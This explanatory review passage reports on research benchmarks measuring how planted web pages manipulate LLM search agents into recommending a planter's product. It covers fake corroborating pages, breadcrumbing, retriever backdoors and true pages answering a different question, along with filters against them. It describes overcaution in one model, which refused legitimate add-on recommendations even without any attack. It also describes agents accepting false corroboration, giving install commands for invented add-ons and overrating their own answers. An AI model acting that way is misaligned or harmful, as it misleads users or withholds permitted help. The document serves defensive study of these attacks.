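Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of planted evidence in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Their framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that invite the agent to recommend a product or service. They ran 13 models in the same scaffold, once without planted material and once with each kind. The planted pages appeared as the first search result or the first three. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the planter's product.

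| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| False claim in the snippet only | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| Three pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 34.1% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% | 61.4% |

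Across all six kinds of attack, the success rate ranged from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. These overall rates understate the danger from the more effective attacks, because three of the six kinds hardly ever worked. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 20.1% of the time overall, but 39.4% of the time for the three kinds in the last three rows of the table.

To test whether three planted pages work better than one simply because they take up more of the results, the team varied the number of pages with Gemini 3 Flash. One planted page in the style of the "three that agree" attack succeeded 39% of the time, two different ones 55% and three 77%. Adding copies of the same fake institution's page made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages down the list. The number of different sources apparently mattered more than how much of the results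 they took up.

An agent that treats planted pages as separate witnesses is accepting false corroboration. A small calculation shows how much this can distort a judgement. Suppose an agent is considering an unfamiliar supplement, and that one in ten such products works, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an independent favourable page is three times as likely to appear if the product works as if it doesn't. Each such page then multiplies the odds by three:

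odds after reading = odds before × 3^(number of independent pages)

The agent finds a laboratory report, a magazine review that cites the report, and a forum post that cites both. If it counts them as three independent sources, the odds become 27 to 9, a 75% chance that the product works. But if the reviewer and the forum user tested nothing themselves, all the evidence comes from the laboratory, and the chance should be 25%. If the seller wrote all three, the pages would have appeared whether or not the product worked, so they should not change the agent's estimate.

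| Pages read | Counted as independent | All based on one real test | All written by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 10% |

Gemini 3 Flash's 39%, 55% and 77% look much closer to the first column than to the others. The match is loose because these figures are shares of answers, not degrees of belief, but a steep rise is expected if an agent counts sources without checking where they come from.

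### Why a second search may not help

An agent that checks a claim about an invented product before repeating it finds only the planter's pages, as with the invented buying criterion, so the check seems to confirm the claim. The agent has to treat the absence of other results, such as a shop that stocks the product or a customer who disliked it, as evidence against the claim.

Luo and colleagues describe Breadcrumbing, an attack designed for agents that check what they find. They observed that later searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page, so their attacker adds one entry to the results of every search and makes the entries support one another over the whole run. This works considerably better than planting a single page, but it requires control of a slot in the results. The attack also weakens voting defences such as RobustRAG, which rely on most pages being genuine.

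*Backdoor in the Loop* describes an extreme case, in which the attacker has corrupted the retriever itself. For questions that triggered the attack, the retriever returned the planted document in every round of searching at least 99.8% of the time. The agent ran about one more round of searching than usual, but its answers still became much less accurate.

### From accepting a claim to dropping it

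Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, followed agents through the whole process. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, mixes planted pages about 154 invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages. The planted pages come in three levels:

1. posts that simply assert the false claim
2. buying guides, rankings and reviews that work the claim into ordinary text
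3. official-looking pages that back it up with ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback

There are 770 planted pages at every level, so the third level is not more persuasive just because it has more pages.

The researchers put 120 shopping questions to ten agents. Each agent first received only page titles, addresses and dates, and had to open a page to read it. The researchers recorded whether the agent came across an invented brand, accepted it as a candidate, looked for independent evidence about it and recommended it. An agent "recovered" if it accepted the brand, then found independent evidence and left the brand out of its recommendations. They ran the whole test twice, the second time with a prompt that warned about poisoned evidence.

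The table gives the share of exposed runs in which the final answer recommended an invented brand, even weakly, as "worth considering".

| Model | Level 1, no warning | Level 3, no warning | Level 1, warning | Level 3, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
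| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 40.3% | 29.7% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 64.5% | 26.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

Without the warning, the average rose from about 43% at the first level to 51% at the third. An AI judge also scored, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognized that evidence was unverifiable or only seemed independent. That average fell more sharply, from 1.02 to 0.33. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". An agent that avoids the invented brand without recognizing the problem with the evidence may have been lucky, and it doesn't alert its user to the planted pages.

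The warning made agents look for independent evidence more often, and they found some in about 17% of exposed runs, up from 2%. The researchers conclude that this checking rarely led to recovery, and Luo and colleagues repeat the point. But the weak spot may instead be that agents rarely checked after accepting an invented brand. With the warning on, they visibly accepted one in roughly 330 runs and then found independent evidence in only 23. They dropped the brand in 17 of those 23. These numbers are small, but the most useful change might be to make an agent recheck its shortlist before it answers.

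The warning added 1.8 searches or page visits per question and about a quarter more text to process, and the judge rated the answers all ten agents gave under attack as slightly less useful. In the Peking University sandbox, a similar prompt also reduced the number of correct picks when there was no attack.

### Models and scaffolds that resist best

The rankings from these benchmarks are not fully consistent. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the planted product in only 0.8% of attacks in SearchGEO, while the newer GPT-5.6-sol recommended invented brands in a third to a half of exposed runs in HAE-GEO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in SearchGEO, but Claude Opus 4.8 failed in up to 52% of runs in HAE-GEO.

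The gap between the overall SearchGEO and HAE-GEO figures does not show that newer models are worse. HAE-GEO counts weak recommendations and uses everyday shopping questions, for which an agent may readily list an extra option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only model in both tests. Its 39.4% on SearchGEO's three strongest attacks is close to its 36% to 44% in HAE-GEO without the warning, so much of the gap may come from the mix of attacks. HAE-GEO, published in September 2026, covers the newest models of these benchmarks, and Kimi-K3 with the warning was the most resistant of them.

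Resistance can also depend on the subject. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most robust models in their tests to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten situations. With three planted pages praising an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. But it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten tests without planted pages, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw itself or the use of its add-ons. An agent can therefore resist every attack because it distrusts real products too. Limiting an agent to read-only access offers little protection against answers like GPT-5.4-mini's, since the user only has to paste the command to install whatever the planter has published.

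The most robust models seem to resist planted evidence in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average and appeared to rely on what it had learned in training, which may be why an unfamiliar add-on fooled it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times and still failed in 9.1% of attacks, so more searching does not by itself make an agent safer.

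Letting a model reason before it answers helped in HAE-GEO. Without the warning, reasoning cut Kimi-K3's failure rate from 47.8% to 38.1% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. Luo and Chen found no such protection in their test with fake products, so the benefit may depend on the attack.

A scaffold can make some models more resistant to planted evidence and others less so. When Chen and colleagues moved three models into OpenClaw's standard scaffold, the overall attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 13.6% for MiniMax-M2.7, but rose from 31.4% to 34.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Pages from fake institutions became 31.8 percentage points more effective against Gemini. A prompt based on published security advice lowered the overall rate for all three models, to between 6.1% and 24.6%.

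Planted pages can influence an answer even when the attack fails. When three planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved noticeably towards the planter's claim. Asking the model to review its own answer is unlikely to reveal the manipulation. On successful attacks in consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside AI judge that did not know about the attack rated them at 0.30.

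### Filters for pages that look ordinary

Developers can also try to remove planted text before the agent reads it. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) compared filters on 247 questions, each with five web pages. A language model rewrote one of the five pages in two ways. One version kept the facts but was better organized and more authoritative, like a page an honest publisher might improve. The other used the same techniques to promote a false claim, which it repeated in at least three places. A good filter should block only the second version.

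Three open-weight models then wrote answers based on the pages. An answer scored one point if it stated the false claim outright, and half a point if it hedged or presented the claim alongside the truth.

| Defence | Attack success | Passages blocked when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo Self-Check (two models) | 51.1% | checks answers, not passages |
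| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% |

The first three defences are general safety tools. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard screen for harmful content, and a calm paragraph containing a false claim doesn't count as harmful. NeMo Self-Check checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer, which it does when the falsehood came from that text. With the third model, Llama 4, NeMo refused 98.4% of answers even without an attack. A benchmark that tested only attacked questions would have scored this as near-perfect protection.

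A weak filter can help the attacker. With Llama 4, filtering with Granite Guardian made the outcome worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes removed genuine passages that contradicted the false claim.

They built the fourth defence, C-GEO Guard, themselves. This small model turns each passage into an embedding and compares it with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation, including fabricated studies, fake expert endorsements and false signs that a page is recent. It blocks any passage that is too similar to one of them. When the rewritten page was honest, it blocked only 2.2% of passages, and the quality of the answers hardly changed.

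The guard's training text was produced in the same way as the test pages, which probably inflates its results. When another model wrote the false pages from an independently written template, the guard cut the attack success rate from 50.6% to 34.4%, a reduction of about a third instead of nearly half. The team didn't test an attacker who knows about the guard and writes pages to evade it, or one who plants several pages. The guard would have little to detect if an attacker stated a falsehood plainly, without fake studies or endorsements.

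*GEO-Flag* (2026) uses a detector to find pages optimized in any way for AI search, then extracts the addresses those pages cite for auditing. The project applied both steps to Google results and to pages retrieved for Gemini, using 1,000 real users' queries, to estimate how common such pages are. Developers can use this kind of detector to choose which pages to examine more closely, but not to determine whether a page is true, because honest publishers may optimize their pages and dishonest ones may not.

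### True pages that answer a different question

Checking facts would not stop every attack either. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) misled agents with pages that were entirely true. In one example, the user asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, and the agent finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. The agent then wrongly gives that film as its answer.

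A team at Duke University took 100 questions from each of four research benchmarks. They changed a detail in each question so that it had a different answer, then added pages that correctly answered the changed version. Three models answered the original questions with and without these pages. The added pages reduced accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52%, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for research.

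The added pages did not always lower scores. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43% to 52.3% on one benchmark, apparently because it sometimes used the neighbouring answer as a clue, and it was rarely misled on other benchmarks. On the benchmark where Tongyi lost 17.3 points, both models received snippets of the added pages in every run the team examined. Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only two.

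A seller could use the same weakness by publishing a truthful page that closely matches what buyers ask for but describes a product that fails one of their requirements. An agent asked for a jug that filters lead might then recommend one that filters only chlorine. The defence is for the agent to compare each page with the exact question. When GPT-5 mini was prompted to do this, the share of answers it copied from the added pages fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. But its accuracy rose only from 52% to 53.7%, compared with about 64% without the added pages.

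These tests assumed that the attacker knew the question, and they selected pages by similarity alone, without a search engine's rating of the site. The 5.9 points therefore measure the effect of the added pages once they are easy to find.

### How much of the research used the live web

None of these benchmarks published anything on the open web, which is typical. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies dating from January 2023 to September 2026. Of these, 11 used the live web, 19 used offline or simulated collections, and four inserted material into real search results. By their count, which omits the defensive prompt in *Lazy Grounding*, 14 studies tested a defence, and almost none let the attacker adapt to it.

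Nine of the studies examined deep research systems, and four of the nine did so on the live web. Those four covered harmful requests from users, safety guardrails, made-up references and what an agent's network traffic reveals. No study planted material for a commercial deep research product to find and then checked whether it appeared in the finished report.

The survey left out news reports and company blogs, so it does not count the journalists' hoaxes or the Ahrefs experiment. It also does not count the Fudan team's paper, which appeared after its cut-off. Those tests reached commercial products on the live web, but mainly chatbots and AI search tools that give short answers. The same test on a deep research product would risk misleading its real users. Luo and colleagues suggest that researchers run it with the vendor's cooperation, in a closed copy of the web.
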